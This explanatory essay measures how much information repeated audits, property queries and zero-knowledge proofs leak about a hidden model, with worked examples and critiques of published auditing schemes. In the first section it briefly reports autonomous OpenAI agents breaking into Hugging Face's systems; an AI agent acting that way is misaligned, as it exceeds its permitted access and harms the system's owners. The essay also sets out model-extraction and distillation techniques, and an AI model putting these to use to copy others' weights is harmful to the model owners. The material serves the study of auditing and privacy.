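# How much repeated verification reveals about a hidden model

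## The setting: a hidden model, questions about it, and what counts as reconstructing it

A hidden model is one whose owner answers questions about it but keeps its code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) secret. For example, a bank may want to show a regulator that its credit model treats men and women alike, or an AI company may want to show a customer that its chatbot refuses dangerous requests, without handing over the model. But every informative answer rules out some of the models the owner could have, so someone who keeps asking may end up with a copy. How long that takes depends on how much information each answer reveals and what kind of copy they want.

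### Where the question arises

Commercial audits are the clearest examples. Auditors want to look inside models, and companies resist because the weights are trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe this conflict as unresolved. They note that even ordinary access through an API, which customers use to send inputs and receive outputs, can let outsiders reverse engineer characteristics of a model. In practice, outsiders may get very little access. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven pre-agreed questions and were not allowed to query the main model involved.

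Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company that will not open up its model's internals might instead offer the auditor more queries or more computing power. In their experiments on estimating the fairness of small classifiers, those two resources mattered more than access to the internals. The trade looks good for the auditor but less clearly so for the owner, since enough queries amount to a kind of access.

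Engineers have built ways to test a model without revealing the developer's weights or the evaluator's prompts. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts inside a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the cloud company running it cannot read it. The design sends the evaluator only aggregate metrics, though in this pilot the staff of AVERI, an auditing institute, also decrypted and graded the model's outputs. Another method is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that a company can use such proofs to certify the accuracy or fairness of a model it never shows. Both methods protect the weights during the check, but neither by itself limits what somebody can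 work out from a long series of results.

The question also comes up in an older, more speculative setting. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) considered two AIs that could cooperate either by trading, with the usual bargaining and enforcement, or by merging. By merging Dai meant something like building a third AI that tries to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions (which score outcomes by how much an agent wants them), then transferring all information and assets to it. Each side would only have to verify the new AI during its construction, which seemed to Dai much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running. Dai returned to merging in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, as one example of how AIs might coordinate more easily than humans can.

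The two sides still need to ask questions even if they watch the construction. To settle the weights in the average, each side probably has to learn something about what the other wants, and each has a reason to slant its own report. They therefore still have to check the existing AIs, and they have to do so before they have a deal, when either side could use what it learns against the other if the talks fail.

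### Who asks, and what they may ask

The owner holds the hidden model and answers questions about it. The verifier asks these questions to check a claim about the model. A rival is a verifier that also wants to reconstruct the model. The owner usually cannot tell a rival from an honest verifier, since both may send the same questions. An honest verifier's records may also reach a rival later.

A property query is a pass-or-fail question about the model as a whole or about its behaviour, such as whether its error rate is below 5%. In an ordinary query to a commercial model, the customer instead sends one input and receives the corresponding output, which often contains much more detail than a yes or a no.

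An adaptive query is one that the verifier chooses after seeing earlier answers. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) sets up fairness auditing this way. In each round, the auditor uses all earlier questions and answers to construct the next question, and updates an estimate of the property being audited.

Each verdict reveals little, but there is some theoretical reason to be cautious about them. Daskalakis and Golowich (2024), in *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle*, studied a learner that has labelled examples and can ask only yes-or-no questions about whether any model in a given class fits a given dataset. These answers are enough for it to learn yes-or-no classifiers efficiently, using a number of examples that grows roughly as the cube of the class's VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class is. The questions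 are about the class, not a particular hidden model, so the result does not directly apply to a rival's position. The paper leaves open whether learning from such limited answers is a benefit or a flaw that permits reconstruction.

### Bits and the candidate set

A guessing game shows how to measure the information in an answer. One player thinks of a whole number from 1 to 16, and the other asks yes-or-no questions. Either answer to "Is it more than 8?" leaves eight possibilities. The next halving leaves four, and after four halvings one number remains. A bit is the amount of information in an answer that halves the possibilities. The uncertainty among 16 equally likely numbers is four bits, because 16 = 2^4, and among N equally likely possibilities it is log2(N) bits.

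Lopsided questions yield less information on average. "Is it 7?" yields four bits if the answer is yes, but that happens only one time in sixteen. A no leaves fifteen numbers and yields log2(16/15), or about 0.09 bits. The yes-or-no reply therefore yields about a third of a bit on average.

The candidate set, which learning theorists call the version space, contains all the models consistent with the answers so far. Leakage is the reduction, in bits, in the rival's uncertainty about the hidden model. For example, an answer that cuts a set of equally likely candidates to a quarter of its size leaks two bits.

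An auditor can use the candidate set by asking about inputs on which the remaining candidates disagree, eliminating the candidates that the answers contradict, and then computing the property from any candidate left. Ajarra and Basu object that this makes the audit a form of model extraction, which means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries. In their alternative, which they illustrate with a bank's lending decisions, the auditor submits a pair of applicants, one from each of two groups, and receives only the difference between the two decisions: 1, 0 or −1. A nonzero answer reveals both decisions, but a zero does not show whether the bank approved both or refused both. In their experiments with limited numbers of queries, the auditor could estimate fairness accurately while many candidate models were still consistent with the answers. So a verifier can sometimes learn the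 property long before a rival could learn the model, if someone designs the questions for this purpose.

### A scoring rule with 40 bits

Real models have far too many candidates to follow by hand, so a small example helps. Suppose a lender looks at five yes-or-no facts about each applicant. The lender has given each fact a weight, a whole number from 0 to 255, and adds up the weights of the facts that hold. Applicants whose total reaches 150 get the loan. The rival knows all of this except the five weights.

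Each weight has 256 = 2^8 possible values, so the candidate set starts with 256^5 = 2^40 members, a little over a trillion. If the rival considers them equally likely, its uncertainty is 40 bits.

Let the true weights be 120, 80, 60, 10 and 5, and let the fifth fact be membership of some protected group. A regulator might use a property query to check that the fifth fact never changes a decision by itself. It could do so only for an applicant whose other facts total between 145 and 149, and no combination of 120, 80, 60 and 10 does, so the model passes. This verdict gives the regulator what it wanted, but it would also let a rival in the regulator's place rule out every set of weights under which the fifth fact would change some applicant's decision.

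### Four kinds of copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sorts extraction attacks by the attacker's goal. The attacker may want the exact weights, a model that answers identically on every input, or a model that agrees on most inputs. The fourth goal, adapted here to a rival that wants to foresee what the owner will do, is a model good enough to predict the owner's choices in the situations that matter. Each weaker goal is easier to reach because the rival can ignore more of the differences between candidate models.

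The rival often cannot recover the exact weights from behaviour alone, however many queries it makes. The lender's first weight could be anything from 90 to 134 without changing the decision for any of the 32 possible applicants. Different weights can also produce the same outputs in a neural network. In networks built from rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, multiplying everything going into a unit by a positive constant and dividing everything coming out by the same constant leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Reordering the units in a layer also leaves them unchanged, and a layer of 16 units has 16!, or about 21 trillion, possible orderings. The rival loses little by this, since all these versions work equally well. It can still get the exact weights if the lender answers property queries about the weights themselves, such as "is the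 first weight below 128?" Forty verdicts, one for each binary digit, are then enough.

A more sensible goal is to match the model's answers on every input, which Jagielski and colleagues call functionally equivalent extraction. The lender's rule allows at most 7,581 different patterns of decisions over the 32 applicants, because an extra fact in an applicant's favour can never turn an approval into a refusal. Specifying one of these patterns takes just under 13 bits, compared with 40 for the weights. Seven well-chosen applicants are enough to identify the lender's pattern, though a rival would not know in advance which seven to choose.

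This goal can be infeasible for neural networks. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks whose output is zero except in one tiny corner of the input space, so the attacker has to search for that corner. When inputs take 256 levels, a network just 15 units wide can require on the order of 256^5 queries, or about a trillion. Ordinary trained networks are far easier to reconstruct. Their attack needed about 150,000 queries for a network of 12,500 parameters and about 1.2 million for one of 100,000. The copy of the larger network disagreed with the original on two of 10,000 test images. These networks had a single hidden layer, and the attacker saw the raw score for every class at full precision.

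Finding a model that agrees with the hidden one on most inputs can take far fewer questions than finding an exact copy. For example, a copy of the lender's rule with 9 instead of 10 as the fourth weight gives a different decision for only one applicant in 32, the one for whom only the second, third and fourth facts hold (149 points instead of 150). A rival can stop there if 97% agreement is enough. Otherwise it must happen to ask about that applicant, and the rarer the disagreement, the longer random questions take to find it. The regulator's property query concerns the whole rule, and a single answer to it rules out this copy, because under the copy the fifth fact would change that applicant's decision by raising the score from 149 to 154.

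Jagielski and colleagues showed this saving clearly when they copied an image classifier for photographs of house numbers. With 250 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 96.4% of test images, and with 4,000 queries, on 97.6%. That is hundreds of times fewer queries than the smallest exact reconstruction above, for a much deeper network. However, the attacker already had the original's training images, without their labels. A simpler attack that didn't use the unlabelled images reached only 79.5% with 250 queries.

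Defining reconstruction as agreement on "most inputs" also requires specifying which inputs. In another of their experiments, on pictures of clothing, copies agreed with the original on 93.4% of test images but only 60.2% of uniformly random ones.

The last rival wants to predict the owner's choices in the situations that matter to it. Suppose it will only deal with applicants for whom the first fact holds. There are 16 of these and at most 168 possible patterns of decisions about them, or about 7.4 bits. Three answers can settle all 16 decisions: the lender approves someone with just the first and second facts, approves someone with just the first and third, and refuses someone with just the first, fourth and fifth. The rival still has only a vague idea of the weights, but this hardly matters for its purposes.

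Jagielski and colleagues put a slightly different goal at the easy end of their scale, matching the original's accuracy at its task. That is enough for a thief who wants a good product, but a rival that wants to predict the owner must also copy the original's mistakes. Even the thief's goal takes many queries when the task is broad. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three AI companies that trained their own models on the outputs of Claude, Anthropic's model. Together they used over 16 million exchanges, ranging from about 150,000 by DeepSeek to over 13 million by MiniMax, and each exchange could return a long text, whereas a verdict returns one bit. The campaigns concentrated on a few valuable abilities, such as coding and the use of tools. For a frontier model, "the situations that matter" may therefore still cover a very wide range, and a rival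 in a negotiation is better placed than a thief mainly because it can often narrow them down.

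## What a zero-knowledge proof hides and what its verdict still reveals

The lender from the scoring example could use a zero-knowledge proof to show a regulator that its rule passes a check without revealing the weights. The regulator still learns that the rule passes, which is information about the model that the proof does not hide.

### A proof about a committed model, step by step

The lender first commits to the model by feeding its five weights and a long random string into a commitment scheme and publishing the short result. This commitment hides the weights, and the lender cannot later claim that it was made from different weights. Suppose the lender left out the random string and published only a hash of the weights, a fingerprint that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A rival could then hash all 2^40 possible sets of weights and look for the match, which is little work for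 modern hardware. ZkAudit, the auditing system presented in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), adds a random string to the weights to block this attack.

The two sides then agree on the statement to be proved, which proof systems need as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) uses the notation C(x, w) = y, where C is the circuit, x the public input, w the owner's secret and y the public output. The owner proves that it knows a w that satisfies this equation. For the lender, x holds the commitment and the threshold of 150, and w holds the weights and the random string. The circuit recomputes the commitment from w, which ties the proof to the right model. It then goes through the 16 combinations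 of the first four facts and checks that adding the fifth never changes the decision. Theory places few limits on which property the owner can prove. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson) showed that, if secure encryption exists, zero-knowledge proofs are possible for every statement in NP. A statement is in NP if someone with the right secret could demonstrate it quickly.

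Next the owner runs the proving program, which is the slow part. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS*, needed 46 minutes to prove one output of a language model with about 250,000 parameters. Finally, the verifier runs a checking program on the proof, the commitment and the statement, and accepts or rejects. This took less than three seconds for the same model.

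### Why the transcript adds nothing to the verdict

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, made "reveals nothing" precise by asking what the verifier could have produced alone. Take everything the verifier sees during the proof: its own random choices and all the messages. The proof is zero-knowledge if, for every efficient verifier, including one that cheats, there is an efficient program that can produce such transcripts without the owner's help. This program, the simulator, gets only the public statement and the assurance that it is true. No efficient test D may tell its transcripts from real ones, except with some negligible error ε:

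|Pr[D accepts a real transcript] − Pr[D accepts a simulated one]| ≤ ε

It may seem odd that anyone can fake a convincing transcript without the secret. One of the proofs in the 1989 paper shows how, and it works with small numbers. Suppose the owner claims that 23 is a square modulo 77, meaning that some whole number times itself leaves remainder 23 after division by 77. Its secret is the root 10, since 10 × 10 = 77 + 23. (Anyone could find this root by trial. In real use the modulus has hundreds of digits.)

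In each round the owner picks a random number, say 5, and sends its square, 25. The verifier flips a coin. On tails the owner must send 5, a square root of 25. On heads the owner must send 5 times the secret 10, which is 50, and the verifier checks that 50 × 50 and 25 × 23 leave the same remainder when divided by 77 (both leave 36). If 23 were not a square, the owner could prepare for heads or tails but not both, and would have about one chance in a million of passing twenty rounds.

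The simulator works backwards. It guesses that the coin will land heads, picks 50 at random, and computes the opening number that will pass the check, 25. Its record, "25, heads, 50", is exactly like the real one, but the simulator never used the root. If the verifier's coin lands tails, the simulator discards the attempt and starts again, so it needs about two attempts per round. The live exchange convinces the verifier because the owner had to send 25 before seeing the coin. Most proofs about models replace the coin flips with the output of a hash function, so that the owner can publish the proof as a single file. In those proofs, the simulator's advantage comes from controlling the hash function or the public setup.

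Suppose a rival could work out something about the weights from the transcript. It could then run the simulator, apply the same method to the simulated transcript and learn the same thing from the verdict alone. The transcript therefore reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the verdict reveals. But the simulator takes the verdict as an input, so the definition of zero knowledge doesn't limit what the verdict reveals.

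This holds for rivals with realistic computing power. A rival with unlimited power might be able to open the commitment, so any count of leakage in bits must exclude it.

### Why a long series of proofs stays safe

The little that each proof may leak builds up over repeated proofs, but extremely slowly. Suppose the owner gives 2^40 proofs, about a trillion, and replacing any one of them with a simulated proof changes the probability that any given test accepts by at most 2^-100. Replacing all of them, one at a time, then changes that probability by at most 2^40 × 2^-100 = 2^-60, which is less than one in a billion billion. At one proof a second, the series would take about 35,000 years.

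Designers allow for this loss when they set security levels. ZkAudit also proves that the owner trained the model honestly, which can take millions of separate proofs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that this reduces security by about 25 bits, so each proof needs 125 bits for the whole to have 100. (Their formula divides the security level by the number of proofs, which must be a slip. The loss is the base-2 logarithm of that number, which is consistent with their estimate.) Their calculation is for the risk of a false proof, but those errors add in the same way.

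The argument's most important condition is that every proof uses fresh randomness. If the owner in the example opens two rounds with the same 25, and the coin lands tails once and heads once, the verifier receives both 5 and 50. It can then divide 50 by 5 to get the secret root, 10.

Each proof must also remain safe against a verifier that has kept records of earlier proofs. Goldwasser and colleagues included an extra input to the verifier in their definition to represent this knowledge, and report that they could not prove repetition safe without it. Their result applies to proofs run one after another. When several interactive proofs run at once, a verifier can delay its challenge in one until it has seen a message in another, so the owner needs a protocol that has been proved safe for simultaneous use.

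This arithmetic does not count the information in the verdicts. Even if the lender gave flawless proofs of the forty verdicts that determine its weights, a simulator would need those verdicts as input, and anyone who has them can work out the weights.

### What lies outside the guarantee

Even a single sensible verdict can reveal a lot. When the lender proves that the fifth fact never changes a decision, the rival can rule out any value of 150 or more for the fifth weight, because such a weight would get an applicant approved with no other facts. That removes 106 of the 256 possible values and therefore 41% of the candidate set, which amounts to about 0.77 bits of information. The rival can then rule out more candidates by checking the other combinations of facts.

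A missing proof can be just as informative. The original theory, in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985), measures knowledge only when the statement being proved is true. When it is false, the prover gives up, and the definition does not cover what the verifier concludes from that. If the regulator knows that the lender would prove fairness whenever it could, it can infer from a missing proof that the model failed. South and colleagues build this inference into their system. A user who doubts that an output came from the certified model can demand a proof, and an owner that cannot produce one has failed the challenge. A refusal reveals less if the owner's policy is to refuse even when its model would pass.

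The circuit also reveals information, because the verifier has to know which computation it is checking. The proofs of South and colleagues implicitly disclose the general type of model, such as whether it is a convolutional network (the usual kind for images) or a transformer (the usual kind for text). South and colleagues think future systems could disguise details like the number of layers, but the proofs would be larger. ZkAudit likewise hides the weights but not the architecture. Knowing the architecture helps a rival because it narrows the candidate set to the possible weights of one design.

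Owners often publish numbers along with the proof, and these can reveal far more than a verdict. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that sends each customer, for example of a bank, the model's decision and a personal fairness certificate. The certificate is a distance within which the customer's other details could change and the decision would be guaranteed to stay the same, whatever their sex or race. The network divides the space of possible inputs into flat-sided regions. To compute the distance, the owner's program starts at the customer's position in this space and searches outwards until it reaches a side that lies on the boundary between approval and refusal.

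Yadav and colleagues state openly that the proof also leaks the number of sides the search went through. In their formal version the simulator receives one such count for every value of the sensitive attribute, together with the decision and the certificate. So "zero-knowledge" here means nothing beyond that list. The counts averaged between 13 and 41 in their tests and are probably a minor leak. (The time needed to generate a proof also depended on them, so a customer with a clock might estimate the count anyway.)

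The certificate seems to reveal much more about the model than a pass does, because it gives the customer's distance from a plane that contains part of the decision boundary. With ten non-sensitive features, a plane has eleven unknown coefficients. Eleven customers could therefore pool their certificates and solve for the plane with linear equations, provided that the certificates all measure distance to the same plane and the customers' positions differ enough. Finding eleven such positions would take some luck or searching.

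In *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model's owner proves a single fairness score instead of issuing certificates for individual customers. The owner computes the score from the model's weights and aggregate facts about the population, such as census averages. A second proof of the same score gives a rival no new information. A rival that could choose the averages would learn more, because the same weights would generally get a different score for each choice.

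Whoever publishes a test result also has to decide how much detail to include. South and colleagues describe a simple bundle that contains a proof for every test input and the model's output on each. They warn that somebody could train a copycat model on these outputs, though they consider the risk smaller for test benchmarks. A further proof can instead hide the individual outputs and confirm only the overall accuracy. On 10,000 images with ten possible labels, the bundle could carry as much as 33,000 bits and the accuracy figure at most about 13. The real gap is smaller, since the labels of an accurate model are mostly predictable. Publishing only the accuracy protects the owner, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the outputs for problems nobody thought to test, such as lower accuracy on the faces of women.

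A verifier can learn the most when it chooses the audit function. A ZkAudit user may send any function F of the training data and weights, and the owner then publishes F's output with a proof that it is correct. The verifier learns nothing else about the data or weights, as Waiwitlikhit and colleagues promise, but F could return all the weights. They point out that an owner may decline an audit that would reveal the training data. Such a request is easy to spot, but an F that returns one carefully chosen bit may look like any other audit, and the owner would have to consider that bit together with everything it has already revealed.

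The time and expense of proving have probably given model owners some protection, since few rivals can ask for thousands of proofs that take most of an hour each. But this protection is weakening. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that an audit to check whether a film recommender was suppressing an item cost 42 cents. Zhang and colleagues report that FairProof took several minutes for a network of 130 parameters, while their own system proved the fairness score of a network with 47 million parameters in under six minutes.

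### Enclaves and trusted parties

A company that distrusts the cryptography could run the same check in a secure enclave, or give its model to an auditor that both sides trust. If either reports only "pass", the rival can rule out exactly the same models as it could with a zero-knowledge proof. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted a zero-knowledge proof to replace such a trusted party. They imagined a protocol that would be secure if an angel truthfully told the verifier whether the prover's claim was correct, and wanted a definition under which a proof could replace the angel, who would also reveal the verdict.

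The three methods require the two sides to trust different things. With an enclave, they rely on the chip's maker and on nobody finding a way to read its memory or infer its contents from timing or power use. With an auditor, they rely on the auditor to be honest and to keep intruders away from the weights. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues think such auditors are rarely practical, because they need access to trade secrets and the two sides often cannot agree on one. With a proof, both sides rely on mathematical assumptions and on the software being implemented correctly. These differences are good reasons to prefer one method to another, but they don't affect how much a truthful answer reveals.

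Trask and others (2020) distinguish input privacy from output privacy. Input privacy means someone can compute with information, or check a computation on it, without seeing it. Output privacy means people who see the result cannot work backwards to the input. Zero-knowledge proofs, enclaves and discreet auditors all provide input privacy. To get output privacy as well, the owner has to restrict the questions or make the answers less exact.

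### Measuring knowledge

Cryptographers have also tried to measure how much an exchange reveals when the amount is not zero, a quantity they call knowledge complexity. Unlike leakage in bits, it accounts for what the verifier can feasibly compute. For example, the prime factors of a large number carry no information in the ordinary sense for someone who already has the number, because the number determines them, but they are still valuable to anyone who could not have found them.

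In 1985, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed the first measure of how much knowledge an exchange conveys. They illustrated it with a reporter deciding whether to call a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could make up the officer's side of the conversation with a one-in-four chance of getting it right, the call conveys at most two bits of knowledge. More generally, an exchange conveys at most k bits if no efficient test can distinguish simulated transcripts from real ones with an advantage above 1 − 2^-k.

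In *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity*, Goldreich and Petrank (1997) found a serious flaw in the 1985 definition. Under that definition, a prover that sends the full solution to a hard puzzle half the time and nothing otherwise reveals at most one bit, the same as a prover that only ever says whether a solution exists. A model owner that flipped a coin to decide whether to release its weights would also be counted as revealing one bit.

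Goldreich and Petrank proposed several replacement measures. In the one they found most intuitive, the simulator may put yes-or-no questions to an all-knowing helper, and the knowledge in an exchange is the number of questions the simulator needs to produce a convincing transcript. Another measures how often a simulator without help produces a convincing transcript, so that one success in 2^k attempts means k bits. They proved that the two measures never differ by more than four bits, for a version of the first in which the helped simulator has to succeed at least half the time.

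The helper version fits a hidden model well. If a rival makes 100 property queries and receives a zero-knowledge proof with each verdict, the simulator needs the helper only for the verdicts, so the series conveys at most 100 bits of knowledge. It may convey much less. For instance, if the rival asks the same question twice about the same committed model, the second verdict conveys no additional knowledge.

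Goldreich and Petrank also give an example in which many small answers together reveal a secret. Alice knows the prime factors of a large number N and Bob does not. Bob may choose any square modulo N, and Alice will tell him the last binary digit of its root. One answer is of little use to him, but he can factor N once he has about as many answers as N has binary digits. If N has 2,048 binary digits, a common size in practice, he needs roughly 2,048 answers.

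## Counting the bits: the most that many answers can reveal

A series of k verdicts reveals at most k bits about a hidden model on average, however cleverly the rival chooses its questions. An owner can work out this limit without knowing who is asking or why. The limit often overstates the danger, because most verdicts reveal much less than a bit. But it is useful for testing claims that a series of checks is safe, and at least one published claim fails this test.

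### The tree of answers

Suppose the lender from the running example answers two questions about its first weight, which the rival knows only to be between 0 and 255. The rival picks its second question after seeing the first verdict:

```
                     below 128?
                   /            \
                pass            fail
                 |                |
             below 64?        below 192?
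             /      \          /      \
          pass     fail     pass     fail
          0–63    64–127   128–191  192–255
```

Each possible weight produces exactly one sequence of questions and verdicts, because the model determines each verdict and the earlier verdicts determine the next question. The true weight of 120 gives a pass and then a fail, which leaves 64 possible values for that weight. The whole candidate set shrinks from 2^40 members to 2^38, so the two verdicts leak log2(2^40 / 2^38) = 2 bits.

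Each verdict splits a branch into at most two, so a tree for k verdicts has at most 2^k endpoints. An adaptive rival can put different questions on different branches. This changes which candidates share an endpoint, but it can't raise the limit. Choosing questions at random can't raise it either, because the rival could flip all its coins in advance and then follow one ordinary tree. Mestel (2019) proved a general version of this in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*. The most that a system with deterministic answers can leak is the logarithm of the number of answer sequences possible under the questioner's best strategy.

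If the endpoints hold n_1, n_2, ... of N equally likely candidates, the average leakage is

Σ (n_i / N) × log2(N / n_i)

This sum is largest when the endpoints are equally full. It then equals the logarithm of the number of endpoints, and that logarithm is at most k.

A lucky rival can learn more than the average. If it asks whether the five weights are exactly 120, 80, 60, 10 and 5, a pass reveals all 40 bits. But the chance that k verdicts leak k + t bits or more is at most 2^-t, because there are at most 2^k endpoints and each one that leaks that much holds at most a 2^-(k+t) share of the candidates. An owner that gives ten verdicts therefore has less than one chance in a thousand of leaking 20 bits or more.

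If each answer can take m values instead of two, there are at most m^k sequences and the ceiling is k × log2(m) bits. For example, an owner that can answer "pass", answer "fail" or refuse to answer can reveal up to 1.58 bits each time. When working out m, the owner has to count every difference the rival can observe, including any in how long the answers take.

Boreale and Pampaloni, in *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, give an example with larger answers. An attacker has a table of ten hospital patients without their names and wants to find one man's row. The attacker may ask two questions about him, first his ZIP code and then, depending on the answer, his discharge date or his age. The possible answers sort the ten rows into six groups, so the ceiling is log2(6), or about 2.58 bits. The groups range from one to three rows, so the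 average leakage is slightly lower, at 2.45 bits. Finding the row for certain takes log2(10), or 3.32 bits.

### How much likelier a correct guess becomes

The average number of bits leaked can be a poor guide to danger, as Smith (2009) pointed out in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*. One of Smith's examples can be adapted to the lender. Suppose the five weights are written as one 40-digit binary number. A reckless lender publishes the whole number if its last three digits are zeros and otherwise publishes nothing, while a steady lender always publishes the last six digits. The reckless lender leaks less on average, about 5.2 bits compared with 6, but its rival learns the entire model one time in eight, while the steady lender's rival still has to guess 34 digits and has one chance in 17 billion of getting them right.

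Smith therefore proposed measuring the chance that the rival's best single guess is right. If this chance is p, the rival's uncertainty, called min-entropy, is log2(1/p), and leakage is how much the answers reduce it. By this measure, the reckless lender leaks about 37 bits.

By this measure, a series of k verdicts can again reveal at most k bits, which means that a correct guess becomes at most 2^k times likelier. This is because a rival that may not ask questions can flip a coin in place of each verdict. With probability 2^-k, all the flips match the verdicts the owner would have given, and the rival makes the same guess as if it had asked. Its chance of success without asking is therefore at least 2^-k times its chance with asking.

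This argument holds even if the candidates aren't equally likely, and it works for rivals with ordinary computing power. It also covers verdicts that come with zero-knowledge proofs, because the rival can simulate the proofs. In the lender's case, a rival that starts with one chance in 2^40 of guessing correctly has at most one in a billion after ten verdicts and one in 1,024 after thirty, and may be certain after forty.

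The same limit applies if the rival wants something less than the exact model, such as a copy that gets 31 of the 32 applicants right. Mestel cites the "miracle" theorem, by Alvim, Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Smith, which covers any rule that scores the rival's guesses from 0 to 1. Whatever the rival believed beforehand, the answers can't multiply its expected score by more than the largest factor by which they could multiply its chance of an exact guess. A related bound covers secrets that are merely connected to the model, such as whether a particular customer's record was in the training data.

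However, the limit is a multiple of the rival's starting chance, so a rival that already has a one-in-four chance of reaching a loose goal may need only two verdicts.

### Why most verdicts reveal less than a bit

A verdict reveals a full bit on average only if the rival considers a pass and a fail equally likely. If it expects a pass with probability p, the average is

h(p) = p × log2(1/p) + (1 − p) × log2(1/(1 − p))

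When the probability p of a pass is 0.99, a pass reveals 0.014 bits. A fail reveals 6.6 bits but happens one time in a hundred, so the average is about 0.08 bits. Forty such verdicts reveal at most 3.2 bits on average, far below the ceiling of 40. Many real audits are probably like this, since owners tend to submit models they expect to pass. But an owner can't count on a verdict revealing only 0.08 bits, because a fail still reveals 6.6.

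A password check is an extreme case. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) calculates that testing one guess at a random 64-bit password reveals about 3.5 × 10^-18 bits on average, because the answer is almost certainly no. If the attacker already thinks the guess has an even chance of being right, the same check reveals one bit. How much an answer reveals therefore depends on what the rival already believes.

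Verdicts also overlap in what they reveal. Suppose the rival asks whether the lender's first weight is below 128 and then, whatever the answer, whether it is below 192. Alone, the first question would reveal 1 bit and the second 0.81 bits. But if the weight is below 128, it is certainly below 192, so the second question reveals nothing. If the weight is 128 or more, both answers to the second question are equally likely, so it reveals one bit. On average the second question adds half a bit, and the pair reveals 1.5 bits instead of 1.81.

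The general rule is the chain rule for entropy (average uncertainty, written H):

H(V1, V2, ..., Vk) = H(V1) + H(V2 given V1) + ... + H(Vk given all earlier verdicts)

Because the model determines the verdicts, the left-hand side equals the average leakage. Earlier verdicts cannot raise the average uncertainty about a later one, so each term on the right is at most what that verdict would reveal alone. Repeated questions are the extreme case. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that removing repeats from a fixed list of questions to a deterministic system leaves the leakage unchanged.

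Related verdicts can still reveal more about one part of the model together than separately. Suppose the rival asks whether the lender's first two weights are either both even or both odd, and then whether the second is even. Neither verdict alone reveals whether the first weight is even, but the two together do. The total is still two bits, one about each weight.

### Forty bits a year from a bank

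Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of count in *ZK-SR117* to argue that an auditing scheme for American banks is safe. A bank uses zero-knowledge proofs to show its supervisor that a model meets a set of controls, such as a limit on the gap in approval rates between white and nonwhite applicants. The name refers to SR 11-7, guidance on managing the risks of models. Federal regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026, according to Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, but the change doesn't affect the arithmetic.

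Ten controls attested every quarter produce 40 verdicts a year, which reveal at most 40 bits. Uddin and colleagues consider this far too little to reconstruct even a fairly small model.

Their own demonstration model shows why this argument fails. It is a logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, that predicts mortgage approvals from four features: income, loan amount, debt relative to income, and loan relative to property value. With the intercept, it has about five parameters, as many as the lender's rule has weights. The parameters hold 40 bits at 8 bits each, which is one year of verdicts, or 160 bits at 32 bits each, which is four years. If the bank approves everyone with a predicted probability above one half, a rival who only wants to reproduce its decisions needs fewer bits. Multiplying all five parameters by the same positive number changes no decision, so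 the rival only has to find four ratios and a sign, or 33 bits if each ratio takes 8.

Forty real verdicts would probably reveal much less than 40 bits. The supervisor sets the controls in advance and checks the same properties every quarter, so the verdicts would overlap and most would be predictable. A bank that retrains its model each quarter would also spread the 40 bits over four versions, although these would probably resemble each other. In Uddin and colleagues' formal definition of the protocol, the bank proves only the single statement that all the controls hold. If it published nothing else, that would be one verdict a quarter, or four bits a year. These points, and not the 40-bit maximum, are good reasons to think the verdicts are fairly safe.

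By the chain rule, dependence between verdicts can only reduce the total information they reveal. Uddin and colleagues get this backwards when they caution that, because the same weights determine every verdict, an adversary who sees all the verdicts together could in principle extract more than the simple count suggests. Yet their own explanation says that correlated bits carry less new information, and they correctly call the count an upper bound.

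More seriously, the demonstration publishes much more than verdicts. Uddin and colleagues divided 32,768 mortgage applications into 32 batches of 1,024 and proved each batch separately. They did this because adding up all the rows in one step overflowed the range of numbers the circuit could handle, and a more elaborate way of adding took too long to compile. Each fairness proof makes four counts public, apparently the number of applicants and of approvals in each of the two groups. Anyone can then add up the counts and compute the gap.

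The sampling rule fixes the group sizes, so only the approval counts reveal anything about the model. An average batch has about 193 nonwhite and 831 white applicants, which allows 194 × 832 combinations of approval counts, or 17.3 bits. The 32 proofs for one control in one quarter can therefore reveal about 550 bits, nearly fourteen times the supposed yearly total.

The other control that Uddin and colleagues implemented concerns calibration, or how well the predicted probabilities match the outcomes, and its proofs publish even more. Each proof sorts its batch into ten bins by predicted probability and publishes three numbers for each bin: the number of applicants, the number of correct predictions, and the sum of the predicted probabilities. For a batch of 1,024 applicants, the first two numbers can take about 2^133.5 combinations of values across the ten bins. The 32 proofs can therefore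 reveal almost 4,300 bits, even without the sums.

| Published result for the 32,768 applications | Most it can reveal, in bits |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail on the approval gap | 1 |
| The gap, from 0 to 1, to five decimal places | about 17 |
| Total approvals in each group | about 27 |
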